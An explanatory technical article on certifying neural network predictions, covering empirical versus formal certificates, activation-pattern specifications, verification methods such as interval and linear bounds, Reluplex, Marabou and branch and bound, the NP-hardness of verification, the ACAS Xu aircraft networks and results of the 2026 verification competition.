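# Empirical and formal certificates that a neural network prediction is safe

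## What it means to certify a prediction

A neural network classifier takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns a label. Even when a classifier does well on test data, a small, deliberately chosen change to an image, often invisible to a person, can switch the label. Engineers who want to use such a network where mistakes have serious consequences therefore look for evidence beyond a good test score. A formal certificate is a proof that a stated condition holds on every input in a stated set. An empirical certificate is a test that a prediction or network has passed, offered as evidence of safety without a proof. Proofs establish more than tests but take a lot of computation, and Kwiatkowska and Zhang's survey of the field, *When to Trust AI* (2023), recommends them for safety-critical and security-critical settings.

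Geng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*, described a test that needs little computation. It records which of the network's internal units, its neurons, an input switches on and off, and compares the result with a pattern typical of the predicted class. They argued that such patterns "can already serve as an empirical certificate of a prediction", even before formal verification scales to large networks, citing an experiment in which none of the manipulated images they generated matched the pattern. In the conference version, published under the same title (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the wording is "empirical certificates or defense mechanisms", with no mention of an individual prediction. The change is small, but certifying one prediction is different from defending a network, and it matters which of them the evidence supports.

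### Networks, neurons and patterns

A feed-forward network passes numbers through a sequence of layers, with no loops. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and adds a constant, its bias. In the networks that Geng and colleagues study, the neuron then applies the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), to the result z. The neuron is "on" if z is positive, which it passes on unchanged, and "off" otherwise, when it outputs zero. The final layer leaves out the ReLU and produces one score per class, and the classifier predicts the class with the highest score. With two classes, a single score is enough, and its sign determines the label.

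Three neurons are enough to show all of this by hand. Let the inputs x1 and x2 lie between −1 and 1, and let

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

h3 = ReLU(x1 − 0.25)

score = h1 + h2 + h3 − 0.5

The neurons h1 and h2 also appear in a worked example by Kwiatkowska and Zhang. A positive score means class A, and any other score means class B. Two inputs give the following values.

| Input (x1, x2) | h1 | h2 | h3 | Score | Label | Neuron states |
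|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0) | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.35 | 1.05 | A | on, on, on |
| (0.1, 0) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | −0.3 | B | on, on, off |

At (0.1, 0) the sum for h3 is 0.1 − 0.25 = −0.15, so that neuron is off and contributes nothing.

An activation pattern lists which neurons must be on, which must be off and which may be either. An input follows the pattern if it puts the neurons in those states. The input (0.6, 0) follows the pattern (on, on, on). It also follows the looser pattern (on, on, either), and so does (0.1, 0), although the network gives the two inputs different labels. Loosening a pattern never reduces the number of inputs that follow it. Every input follows (either, either, either), so that pattern can't be used to tell classes apart.

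For a real network, researchers build a pattern by running many examples of one class through the network and keeping the neurons whose state is the same for nearly all of them. The result is an unproved pattern, which is only a regularity in the examples. A verifier is a program that tries to prove a property or find an input that violates it. If a verifier proves that every input following the pattern gets the same label, the pattern becomes a proved pattern. The claim by Geng and colleagues concerns unproved patterns.

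### Specifications

To prove that a network behaves well, we must first specify what behaving well means. A specification consists of a set of inputs and a condition that the network's output must meet for every input in the set. Kwiatkowska and Zhang call the condition that defines the input set the precondition and the condition on the output the postcondition. A counterexample is an input in the set for which the output violates the postcondition.

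Most verification work uses sets of inputs around a reference input. The perturbation ball of radius ε contains every input that differs from the reference by at most ε. The usual L-infinity version lets each coordinate change by up to ε, so every pixel in an image can change slightly at the same time. For the three-neuron network, a specification might require class A for every input within 0.1 of (0.6, 0), which means x1 between 0.5 and 0.7 and x2 between −0.1 and 0.1.

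An activation pattern can also define the set. The statement "every input that follows (on, on, on) gets class A" is a specification, and a verifier can try to prove it. The corresponding statement for (on, on, either) is false, because (0.1, 0) is a counterexample. The inputs that follow a pattern can fill a large, irregular region. Geng and colleagues favor patterns for this reason, objecting that a ball around one data point covers only a tiny part of the inputs that belong to a class.

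### The claim, the evidence and the check

Computer scientists certified individual outputs long before they applied the idea to neural networks. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) describes programs that return a witness along with each answer. A separate and usually much simpler program, the checker, takes the input, the answer and the witness, and accepts the answer only if the witness proves it correct.

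Their introductory example is testing whether a graph is bipartite, which means that one can color its vertices red and green so that every edge joins a red vertex to a green one. An ordinary program returns yes or no, and the user has to trust it. A certifying program that answers yes also returns a coloring, and the checker confirms that the two ends of every edge have different colors. If the answer is no, the program returns a cycle with an odd number of edges, since colors cannot alternate all the way around such a cycle. The user doesn't need to know how the program found either answer, or whether it contains bugs that would show up on some other graph.

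A certificate in this sense consists of a claim, evidence for it, and a check that links the two. Here the claim is that the graph is bipartite, and the evidence is the coloring. The check consists of a mechanical procedure (go through the edges) and a reason why passing it supports the claim. McConnell and colleagues insist on the reason as well as the procedure, because a simple checker is not enough if the user cannot see why the witness proves the answer. Safety engineers divide their arguments similarly. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) describes the argument as the rule that connects what one knows or assumes to the claim under investigation.

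For an activation pattern, the evidence is the list of neuron states that the input produced, and the mechanical procedure is to compare that list with the pattern. This takes almost no time and is the same whether or not the pattern has been proved. A match with a proved pattern places the input in a region where a verifier has established that the label never changes. The support for an unproved pattern is the observation that ordinary members of the class often match it, while the manipulated inputs that somebody tried did not.

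*Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (Geng, Le and colleagues, 2022) proposed patterns as specifications and suggested that verified patterns could serve as certificates for predictions. The 2024 paper extends the word "certificate" to patterns that no verifier has checked, adding "empirical" to mark the difference. This usage is reasonable as long as readers notice the adjective.

### Correct, stable and safe to act on

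Running the network already shows which label it gives an input. A certificate is informative only if it claims something more, and people may mean any of several things when they call a prediction "safe".

One possible meaning is that the label is correct. In the bipartite example, mathematics supplies an exact definition of the right answer, but no comparable definition exists for a picture of a handwritten 7. Geng and colleagues call this a chicken-and-egg problem, because people use machine learning when they cannot define a class precisely, yet a proof of correctness would need that definition. In practice, the nearest substitute is a human annotator's label, which new inputs don't have when the network is in use.

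Most formal certificates are instead claims that the label is stable, meaning that it stays the same throughout a perturbation ball. Published definitions differ on whether the label must also be correct. Kwiatkowska and Zhang define local robustness at an input x with true label y by requiring that every input in the ball around x, including x itself, receives the label y. Geng and colleagues, in their 2022 paper, require only that every input in the ball receives the same label the network gives to x. A network that mislabels an image can therefore satisfy the second definition at that image, but not the first. For example, if the true class of (0.6, 0) in the three-neuron network were B, a proof that every input within 0.1 of it gets class A would prove that a wrong label is stable.

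Their 2022 paper includes a real example of a proved prediction that differs from the image's label. One test image in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, is labeled 7 but follows a pattern that the verifier had proved for the digit 1. They present the image as a sign that the data can be imperfect, and they may be right about this digit. But the proof can't settle that, because it establishes only that the network assigns 1 to every input that follows the pattern, which would be true even if the person who wrote the digit had meant a 7.

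Whether it is safe to act on the label is a separate question that depends on more than the network. Kwiatkowska and Zhang use "safe" informally for a decision that satisfies a given property, as is common in the verification literature. Safety engineers use the word more broadly. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025), a paper on automated vehicles, treats safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, a property of the whole system that engineers must argue for in a specific context. In an example from Kwiatkowska and Zhang, changing a single pixel of a dashboard camera image to green changed the network's classification from a red traffic light to a green one. They call this potentially unsafe if the car has no fallback measure. The same wrong label might do no harm in a car with a second, independent check on the signal. Even when the label "green" is correct and perfectly stable, it is not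 safe to drive on while a pedestrian is still crossing.

Engineers make the broader claim in an assurance case, a structured argument from evidence to a bounded statement about deployment. According to *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), that statement should identify, among other things, the versions of the system and model, the tasks, the operating conditions and the criteria for acceptable risk. The argument includes a subclaim about the model's behavior, alongside others about matters such as fault containment, recovery and human interaction. A certificate for a prediction can support the subclaim about behavior but cannot replace the rest of the argument.

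### One prediction or a whole network

A certifying program, in the sense of McConnell and colleagues, proves that one particular output is correct, but not that the program as a whole is correct. Verifying the whole program would cover all its outputs at once, but certifying one output is more practical. For example, checking a given graph coloring is far easier than proving that a large program has no bugs.

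A certificate for a neural network can cover one prediction or the whole input space. A local proof certifies one prediction by showing that the network gives the same label to the input and its close neighbors. Global robustness concerns the stability of predictions over the whole input space. Combining local proofs does not produce a global one, even for inputs of the same class. Geng and colleagues give an example from MNIST. For one image of a 1, the closest of 6,000 training images of that digit is at a distance of 0.5294, measured by the largest change in any pixel. A counterexample exists at a distance of 0.2, so no valid proof about a ball around the first image can reach the second.

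Researchers often report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that a network classifies correctly and for which a verifier has proved that the label stays the same throughout the ball around the input. This figure summarizes many separate certificates but does not certify a new input, which needs its own proof or a statistical argument that it resembles the test inputs.

A proved pattern is between a single ball and the whole input space in scope. The verifier runs once for the pattern, and after that a simple comparison shows whether a new input follows it and is therefore covered. An input that does not follow the pattern gets no certificate, but its prediction may still be correct. In the three-neuron network, the input (0, 1) switches on only h1 and scores 0.5, so it gets class A without following (on, on, on). If A is the right answer, a system that rejected every input outside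 that pattern would discard a good prediction.

### No failures, few failures and none found

Claims about the same specification can also differ in strength. The strongest claim is that no input in the set fails. It covers infinitely many inputs, and a single counterexample refutes it. A formal certificate proves such a claim. An attempt to produce a certificate can end in a proof, a counterexample, or no answer.

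A weaker claim is that at most a certain share of the inputs fails. Kwiatkowska and Zhang use the term quantitative verification for computing the proportion of inputs that satisfy the condition. This proportion depends on how likely each input is assumed to be, so it can change if the inputs met in use differ from those assumed. If the bound comes from random samples, it holds only at a stated confidence and is a statistical certificate. Such a bound still allows counterexamples. If one input in a thousand fails, a user who draws inputs at random will rarely meet a failure, but an attacker who has found a failing input can submit it every time.

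The weakest claim is that nobody found a failure. The earlier requirement was that every input within 0.1 of (0.6, 0) gets class A. At the four corners of that square, the network's score is 0.75 where x1 = 0.5 and 1.35 where x1 = 0.7, so all four corners get class A. These evaluations show the class of those four inputs only. Extending the result to the rest of the square requires an argument about how the score behaves between the corners. McConnell and colleagues likewise note that testing ordinary software does not show the absence of bugs.

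A proof that no input fails implies both of the weaker claims, but a weaker claim does not imply a stronger one. A search that finds no failures bounds the share of failures only if the searcher drew the inputs at random from a known distribution. Hand-picked corners and inputs that an attack algorithm has optimized to cause errors do not meet that condition. Geng and colleagues tested the claim about unproved patterns by using attack algorithms on a network for which they could not verify the patterns. Their result is therefore the weakest kind of claim, that none of the manipulated images they generated followed the pattern.

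## How a verifier proves a property

Checking the four corners of the square around (0.6, 0) left the points between them open. A verifier has to cover all of those points at once, by deciding whether the following statement is true:

for every x in the input set, the network's output at x meets the output condition.

For the three-neuron network, let the input set be the ball of radius r around (0.6, 0). Then x1 lies between 0.6 − r and 0.6 + r, and x2 lies between −r and r. The output condition is that the score is positive. Most verifiers negate this condition and look for a counterexample, which here is an x in the ball with a score of zero or less. If none can exist, the property holds.

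A verifier returns "proved", "violated" or "undecided". A violation comes with a counterexample, which anyone can check by running the network on it. "Undecided" means that the verifier ran out of time or that its method was too coarse. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) defines a verifier as sound if every property it reports as proved is true, and as complete if it reports every true property as proved. Neither quality implies the other. A program that tries some inputs and returns "proved" whenever it finds no counterexample is complete, because a true property has no counterexamples, but it is not sound. A program that always returns "undecided" is sound but not complete. Both definitions usually refer to the network as a mathematical function on real numbers, not to the rounded arithmetic of the computer that runs it.

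### Interval bounds

The cheapest sound method tracks the lowest and highest value that each quantity in the network can take. In the ball of radius r, the sum x1 + x2 is at least 0.6 − 2r, and so is x1 − x2. The third neuron's sum, x1 − 0.25, is at least 0.35 − r. For r up to 0.3 none of these lower limits is negative, so the ReLUs leave them unchanged, and adding them gives

score ≥ (0.6 − 2r) + (0.6 − 2r) + (0.35 − r) − 0.5 = 1.05 − 5r.

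The bound is positive for every radius below 0.21. At radius 0.1 it is 0.55, which proves the specification that checking the four corners could not prove. At radius 0.3 it is −0.45, so the verifier returns "undecided".

The property is still true at 0.3. The interval for h1 reaches its lowest value when x2 = −r, and the interval for h2 does so when x2 = r. No input has both values of x2, but the intervals don't capture the fact that the two neurons share an input. The true limit is 0.35, because the score at (0.25, 0) is zero, which means class B, and no closer input has a score that low.

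### Linear bounds

A verifier can keep the connection between neurons by bounding each one with a formula in the inputs instead of two numbers. At radius 0.3 this is easy, because none of the three sums drops below zero anywhere in the ball. (At the corner (0.3, −0.3) the sum for h1 is exactly zero, where the "on" and "off" formulas agree.) Each ReLU can therefore be left out:

score = (x1 + x2) + (x1 − x2) + (x1 − 0.25) − 0.5 = 3·x1 − 0.75.

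The x2 terms cancel. Since x1 is at least 0.3, the score is at least 0.15, and the proof is finished.

At radius 0.34 the sums for h1 and h2 range from −0.08 to 1.28, so either neuron may switch off. The third neuron's sum stays above zero. For an undecided neuron whose sum z ranges from l (negative) to u (positive), linear bound propagation encloses the ReLU between two straight lines:

α·z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u·(z − l) / (u − l).

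The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph over that range. The lower line passes through the origin and can have any slope α between 0 and 1. CROWN, a widely used method that Kwiatkowska and Zhang describe, carries these bounds through the layers until it has bounded the output by linear functions of the input. A single formula gives the lowest value of a linear function over a ball.

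The bound depends on the choice of α. With α = 0, the lower bound on the score at radius 0.34 is −0.49, no better than the interval bound. With α = 1, the lower bound is again 3·x1 − 0.75, which is at least 0.03 because x1 is at least 0.26. So the linear method proves the property even though two neurons remain undecided.

| Radius | Lowest score by intervals | Lowest score by lines (α = 1) | True lowest score | Correct answer |
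|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.45 | Proved |
| 0.30 | −0.45 | 0.15 | 0.15 | Proved |
| 0.34 | −0.49 | 0.03 | 0.03 | Proved |
| 0.36 | −0.50 | −0.03 | −0.02 | Violated, for example at (0.24, 0) |

A negative bound alone does not prove a violation. In the last row, the verifier still has to find the input (0.24, 0) and run the network on it.

The lines give a good bound here because the score adds up its neurons with positive weights, so a lower bound on the score needs only the lower lines. The verifier needs the upper lines to compute a lower bound when weights are negative, or an upper bound when they are positive, and the upper lines are loose in the middle of the range. In deep networks, looseness in one layer also widens the ranges in the next. Linear bound propagation is sound, but this looseness makes it incomplete.

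### Exact encodings

Complete methods describe each ReLU exactly. One way is to give every undecided neuron a variable δ that must be 0 (off) or 1 (on). For h1 at radius 0.34, with z1 = x1 + x2, the constraints are

h1 ≥ 0, h1 ≤ 1.28·δ

h1 ≥ z1, h1 ≤ z1 + 0.08·(1 − δ).

Setting δ = 0 forces h1 = 0 and z1 ≤ 0. Setting δ = 1 forces h1 = z1. Adding the same constraints for h2, the linear formulas for the rest of the network and the condition "score ≤ 0" turns the question into a mixed-integer linear program, a standard problem type for which commercial solvers exist. If the solver finds that no values satisfy all the constraints, the property is proved. The numbers 1.28 and 0.08 come from the interval calculation, and Kwiatkowska and Zhang note that tighter ranges make the program much easier to solve.

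For two undecided neurons one can also go through the cases by hand:

- If both are on, the score is 3·x1 − 0.75, which is at least 0.03.
- If h1 is on and h2 is off, then x2 ≥ x1, and the score is 2·x1 + x2 − 0.75. This is again at least 3·x1 − 0.75. The case with h1 off and h2 on is its mirror image.
- If both are off, then x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 are both at most zero, so x1 is at most zero. No input in the ball satisfies that.

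Solvers for satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) organize such case distinctions for much larger problems by combining a search over true-or-false choices with a procedure for arithmetic. General SMT solvers worked poorly on neural networks because they tended to enumerate the cases. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) introduced a solver that postpones the case distinctions. It extends the simplex method, the classic algorithm for linear programs, which starts from a trial assignment of values and repairs violated constraints one by one.

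Reluplex represents each neuron by two variables, its sum and its output, and temporarily allows them to be inconsistent. Katz and colleagues illustrate this on a network with one input and two hidden neurons, asking whether some input between 0 and 1 produces an output between 0.5 and 1. All variables start at zero. The solver raises the network's output to 0.5, which requires the first hidden neuron to output 0.5. That neuron's sum is still zero, so the solver raises it to 0.5 as well. The input must then also be 0.5, which makes the second neuron's sum −0.5. The second neuron's output of zero is already correct, so the solver has found a valid input, 0.5, without splitting the problem into cases. Reluplex splits a neuron into an "on" case and an "off" case only after it has had to repair that neuron five times.

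Katz and colleagues compared Reluplex with existing tools on eight simple problems about two aircraft networks, allowing four hours for each problem. Two of the four SMT solvers solved none, and the other two solved two each. The mixed-integer solver Gurobi solved three almost at once, but ran out of time whenever it had to split cases. Reluplex solved all eight, taking at most 93 seconds on each.

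Reluplex's successor is the verifier Marabou. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes the current version, which no longer uses the Reluplex procedure by default. It measures the total amount by which a trial assignment violates the ReLUs and tries to reduce that total to zero. When it must split, it picks the neuron that affects the total most. It also computes CROWN-style linear bounds every time the search reaches a new state, so it now combines exact and approximate methods.

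### Branch and bound

Branch and bound is the general form of this combination. The verifier first computes a bound on the whole problem using a fast method. If the bound is too loose, it splits the problem in two and repeats the process on each part, where the bound is usually tighter.

Suitable lower lines prove the property at (0.6, 0) without a split, but a property for the opposite class needs one. The network assigns class B to (0.1, 0), and the verifier must prove that the score is at most zero everywhere within 0.14 of that point. In this region x1 is at most 0.24, so h3 is always off, and the sums for h1 and h2 range from −0.18 to 0.38. Intervals give an upper bound on the score of 0.26, and the upper lines give 0.07. Both bounds are above zero, so the property is still undecided and the verifier splits on h1.

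- With h1 off, the score is h2 − 0.5. That is at most 0.38 − 0.5 = −0.12, and this branch is closed.
- With h1 on, the linear bound is still 0.07, so the verifier splits on h2 too. If h2 is on, the score is 2·x1 − 0.5, at most −0.02. If h2 is off, the score is x1 + x2 − 0.5, at most −0.12.

All the branches are closed, so the property is proved. Two undecided neurons allow four combinations, but the verifier needed only three branches because the fast bound closed "h1 off" without splitting on h2. On large networks, nearly all of the savings in computation come from closing branches early like this.

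A verifier can also split the input set, for instance by cutting the range of x1 in half. This works well when there are few inputs, and Marabou's parallel mode does it by default only for networks with at most ten inputs. For images, verifiers usually split on neurons. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reproduces the developers' description of α,β-CROWN, which won that competition. The verifier adjusts the slopes α by gradient ascent to tighten the bounds, includes the on and off constraints from earlier splits when computing the bounds, and runs on graphics processors.

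The finished search tree is a proof that another program can check, much like the colorings and odd cycles that McConnell and colleagues require of a certifying algorithm. In a ReLU network, each leaf of the tree is a set of linear constraints that cannot all hold, and a short list of multipliers is enough to show this. For the ball of radius 0.34 around (0.6, 0), the tree has one leaf. Adding h1 ≥ x1 + x2, h2 ≥ x1 − x2 and h3 ≥ x1 − 0.25 once each, and x1 ≥ 0.26 three times, gives a score of at least 0.03, which contradicts "score ≤ 0".

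Such evidence is valuable because verifiers are complicated programs that often calculate with rounded numbers. Katz and colleagues monitored the rounding error in Reluplex but acknowledged that this did not guarantee soundness. Marabou can now write out the tree with its multipliers. Wu and colleagues report certificates for 113 of 180 benchmark properties of the aircraft networks. These certificates have more than 1.46 million leaves in total. Marabou's own checker confirmed over 99.99% of them, and a trusted SMT solver confirmed the others.

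### Why the cost grows

Each undecided neuron can be on or off, so n of them allow up to 2^n cases. For 300 neurons, that is about 2 × 10^90. A larger ball usually leaves more neurons undecided, which increases the running time. Katz and colleagues proved that the label of one aircraft network is stable around a particular input at five radii. The proof took 6 seconds at radius 0.01, 221 seconds at 0.025, 1,331 seconds at 0.05 and 14,560 seconds at 0.1.

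They also argued that no method can avoid such growth on every network, because the problem is NP-complete. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a short justification that a computer can check quickly. A fast algorithm for any NP-complete problem would give a fast algorithm for every problem in NP, and computer scientists widely believe that no such algorithm exists. Here the question is whether a counterexample exists. The counterexample itself is a short justification for a "yes", but proving safety means justifying a "no", which may require an enormous search tree.

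The argument for hardness translates a known NP-complete problem, 3-SAT, into a network. A 3-SAT formula consists of clauses such as "X0 or X1 or not X2", each with three parts, and the question is whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause. Let each variable be an input of the network, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and write "not x" as 1 − x. A clause with parts a, b and c becomes

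clause = 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c),

which is 1 if at least one part is true and 0 if none is. The network adds up its clauses. If there are m of them, the total equals m exactly when the input satisfies the whole formula. A verifier that can tell whether the total ever reaches m has therefore solved the 3-SAT problem.

The difficulty is that a network also accepts inputs between 0 and 1. If every input is 0.5, the parts of each clause add up to 1.5, so every clause outputs 1 even when no true-or-false assignment satisfies the formula. Katz and colleagues added neurons to exclude such inputs, but Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, showed that the added neurons let 0.5 through. They replaced them with

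ReLU(1/2 − x) + ReLU(x − 1/2) − 1/2,

which is zero only at x = 0 and x = 1. Requiring this to be zero for every input completes the translation.

Sälzer and Lange also repaired the other half of the argument, that a "yes" always has a short justification. Katz and colleagues had used the counterexample itself as the justification, but had not shown that a "yes" always has one whose coordinates can be written with reasonably few digits. Sälzer and Lange instead used a list of which neurons are on and which are off. Given that list, the remaining problem is a linear program, which computers can solve in polynomial time. The same reasoning shows that verification takes polynomial time if the number of ReLU neurons stays below a fixed limit, however many inputs there are.

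This is also why activation patterns suit verifiers. In Marabou, requiring a neuron to be on means setting the lower bound of its sum to zero, and the verifier doesn't need to split on any neuron that a pattern fixes. In the small network, the pattern (on, on, on) fixes every neuron, so no splits are needed. The third neuron is on only if x1 is greater than 0.25, and then the score 3·x1 − 0.75 is positive, so every input that follows the pattern gets class A.

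NP-completeness implies that any complete verifier will be very slow on some networks, unless P = NP. Sälzer and Lange proved that the problem stays hard even for networks with a single hidden layer and one output, and for networks whose weights and biases all take one of three values. But NP-completeness does not show that any particular network is hard to verify. A large network can be easy if most of its neurons keep the same state throughout the ball.

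Two networks that compute the same function can differ in how hard they are to verify. The 2026 competition included problems made with ReluSplitter, a tool that rewrites a network so that neurons with a fixed state become undecided while the outputs stay the same. Another set consisted of 100 random 3-SAT formulas turned into networks with the translation used to prove that verification is hard. The organizers knew in advance which formulas were satisfiable, so they could test verifiers for wrong answers.

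### The aircraft collision-avoidance networks

The standard example of a realistic verification task is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers had stored the advice for every situation in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, too large for the certified hardware on board. An experimental version replaced the table with 45 networks that together need less than 3 megabytes, one for each combination of five possible previous advisories and nine values of the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network has 300 ReLU neurons in six layers. Its five inputs are the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), two angles and the speeds of both aircraft. Its five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak or strong turns to the left or right, and the system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

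Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for these networks. The third is that the network never advises "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead and moving toward the aircraft. The specification covers every input with a distance between 1,500 and 1,800 feet, an angle to the intruder within 0.06 radians of straight ahead, nearly opposite headings, and speeds of at least 980 and 960 feet per second. The output condition is that "clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score. Reluplex proved this for all 42 networks tested in a total of 28,156 seconds, about 11 minutes per network. The proof applies to each advisory separately and does not cover the flight that results from a series of them.

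Other properties took much longer to check or turned out to be false. One proof about a distant intruder took 50 hours for a single network. The check of another property, that a network never advises a strong turn when vertical separation is large, timed out. The second property states that "clear of conflict" never gets the worst score when the intruder is far away and much slower. Reluplex found counterexamples in 35 of the 36 networks tested. Katz and colleagues later judged this behavior acceptable because the networks are strongly biased toward repeating their previous advisory, so the counterexamples showed that the specification was badly chosen. The counterexample to the eighth property showed that a network disagreed with the original table, an error the researchers planned to correct by retraining.

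Reluplex searched far fewer than 2^300 cases, because after it had split on about a tenth of the neurons, tighter bounds often fixed all the others. For the first property, it made about 1.5 million splits across the 41 networks on which it succeeded.

The published times for all ten properties add up to 877,353 seconds, a little over ten days, for 166 answers. The 2026 competition used the same ten properties but extended the first four to all 45 networks, which makes 186 problems. Ladner and colleagues gave each tool a time limit of 116 seconds per problem, or six hours in total, whereas Reluplex could spend days on some of these problems. A tool that exceeds the limit on a problem gets no points for it.

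## How large a network can be verified in 2026

The aircraft networks are no longer a hard test. In the 2026 competition, three tools solved all 186 of those problems within the time limit, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. Many of the proofs took the winning tool about two seconds each. Researchers still write that verification does not scale. Geng and colleagues, for example, wrote this when they proposed using unproved patterns until it does. Whether the claim is right depends on whether it refers to the size of the network, the size of the input set or the kind of property. Verifiers have proved properties of a network with 138 million parameters (weights and biases), but they still fail on many problems about networks with fewer than 80,000 parameters.

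### The 2026 competition

Each problem in the competition consists of a network, a specification and a time limit. A tool gains 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and loses 150 for a wrong answer. Ladner and colleagues group related problems into benchmarks and rescale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100. A benchmark with 12 problems therefore counts as much toward the final score as one with 1,080. All tools ran on cloud machines of equal cost. The regular track had 3,373 problems in 24 benchmarks, which the participating teams chose by vote.

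α,β-CROWN won with 2,344 of 2,400 possible points. It solved 3,164 problems, or 94%, by finding 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck, a new verifier written with AI coding tools, came second with 3,108, and PyRAT, from the French research institute CEA List, was third with 2,679. α,β-CROWN had also won the year before, ahead of NeuralSAT and PyRAT, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. Comparing the two years' scores would not measure progress, because the 2025 regular track had only 16 benchmarks.

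The 94% figure depends heavily on the mix of problems. Almost a third of the problems come from one benchmark, safeNLP, whose networks have about 4,000 parameters. Both leading tools solved all 1,080 of them. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal entry, searches for a counterexample and then computes linear bounds, without splitting the problem. It still solved 1,551 problems, 46% of the total. Of the 209 problems that α,β-CROWN failed to solve, 190 belong to five image classification benchmarks.

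### Parameters, inputs and difficulty

The number of parameters is a poor guide to which problems are hard, as a selection of the 2026 benchmarks shows.

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 32 of 32 |
| Aircraft networks | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Image generators (cGAN) | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 20 of 21 |
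| VGG-16 | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |

The lattice networks can be very large, but they have only two inputs, so a verifier can split the input set until most neurons stay in one state on each piece. This approach is infeasible for an image with thousands of inputs, because halving the range of each one would produce more than 2^1000 pieces.

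VGG-16, a photograph classifier, has by far the most parameters and inputs in the table, yet α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties. This shows that verifiers can load and analyze a network of this size, but not that they could prove ordinary robustness properties for most of its predictions. The 18 properties range from changes to a single pixel to changes to all 150,528 input values. If only one pixel can change, the change initially reaches only nearby neurons, because the first layers of VGG-16 apply filters to small patches of the image. The verifier can compute the other neurons in those layers exactly by running the network once. Standard image classifiers also tend to have counterexamples at the radii that researchers use to test robustness. Since VGG-16 had none for any of the 18 properties, the allowed changes were probably mild.

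The vision transformers are small but hard to verify. A transformer is a network built around attention, which computes how much each part of the input should influence each other part. The two models in the benchmark have only two and three layers because its designers shrank them to make verification more feasible. They classify small color pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard collection with ten classes, and get about 60% right. The perturbation radius is 1/255, or one step on a scale of 256 brightness levels. Even so, α,β-CROWN failed to decide 77 of the 200 problems in the 100 seconds allowed for each.

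This success rate of 61.5% is not a certified accuracy, because the designers had removed images for which an attack found a counterexample and images that a basic linear-bound method could prove. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 problems, but a wrong proof would probably go unnoticed because the benchmark excludes known counterexamples.

### Certified accuracy on whole test sets

One of the new benchmarks includes figures on complete test sets for six image classifiers, which Konstantin Kaulen, one of the competition's organizers, produced by certified training. This training uses interval bounds to penalize the network for errors that a perturbation might cause, which favors weights that keep the bounds tight. α,β-CROWN had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test images per network. TinyImageNet, the second dataset, has 200 classes.

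| Dataset and radius | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 658 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 1,433 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 134 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 132 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 236 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 401 |

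At a radius of 8/255, a faster verifier would barely raise certified accuracy. The CNN-7 network classifies 5,719 of the 10,000 images correctly, and α,β-CROWN proved 3,549 of those predictions stable and timed out on 134. Even if all 134 were stable, proving them would raise certified accuracy only from 35.49% to 36.83%. At least 2,036 correct predictions have counterexamples, so no verifier can prove them stable, and raising certified accuracy much further would require a better network.

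Computing time matters more at 2/255, where the results don't show which of the two networks is more robust. The wide network has a higher standard accuracy than the narrower one but a lower certified accuracy, which could be because it timed out more than twice as often rather than because it is less robust. If every property that timed out were true, its certified accuracy would be 74.61%, while the narrower network could reach at most 72.62%.

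Of the 60,000 queries, 2,994 (5%) timed out after 1,000 seconds each, which adds up to almost 35 days of computation. The competition used 60 of the queries, selected to include many slow ones and some that had timed out. α,β-CROWN solved 38 of the 60, and Vibecheck solved 33.

### Properties of the whole input space

Each of these image properties concerns a region around one image. Verifiers can also prove properties of an entire input space if the network is small and has few inputs. The competition included control networks with two to six inputs and at most about 4,000 parameters. Their safety conditions must hold for every state in a bounded space. Three tools solved all 12 of these problems.

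Global robustness is harder because it involves two inputs at a time. In its simplest form, it requires that any two inputs within ε of each other get the same label. Almost every useful classifier violates this somewhere. The three-neuron network, for example, assigns class A to (0.2501, 0) and class B to (0.2499, 0). *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) therefore requires equal labels only when the network's confidence, computed from its scores, is high for both inputs.

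The TwoSafe verifier analyzes both inputs together and tracks the difference between them. In the three-neuron network, the sum x1 + x2 ranges from −2 to 2, so a verifier that bounds the two runs separately must allow for a difference of up to 4. But if each coordinate differs by at most 0.1 between the two inputs, the two sums differ by at most 0.2, and so do the two outputs of h1.

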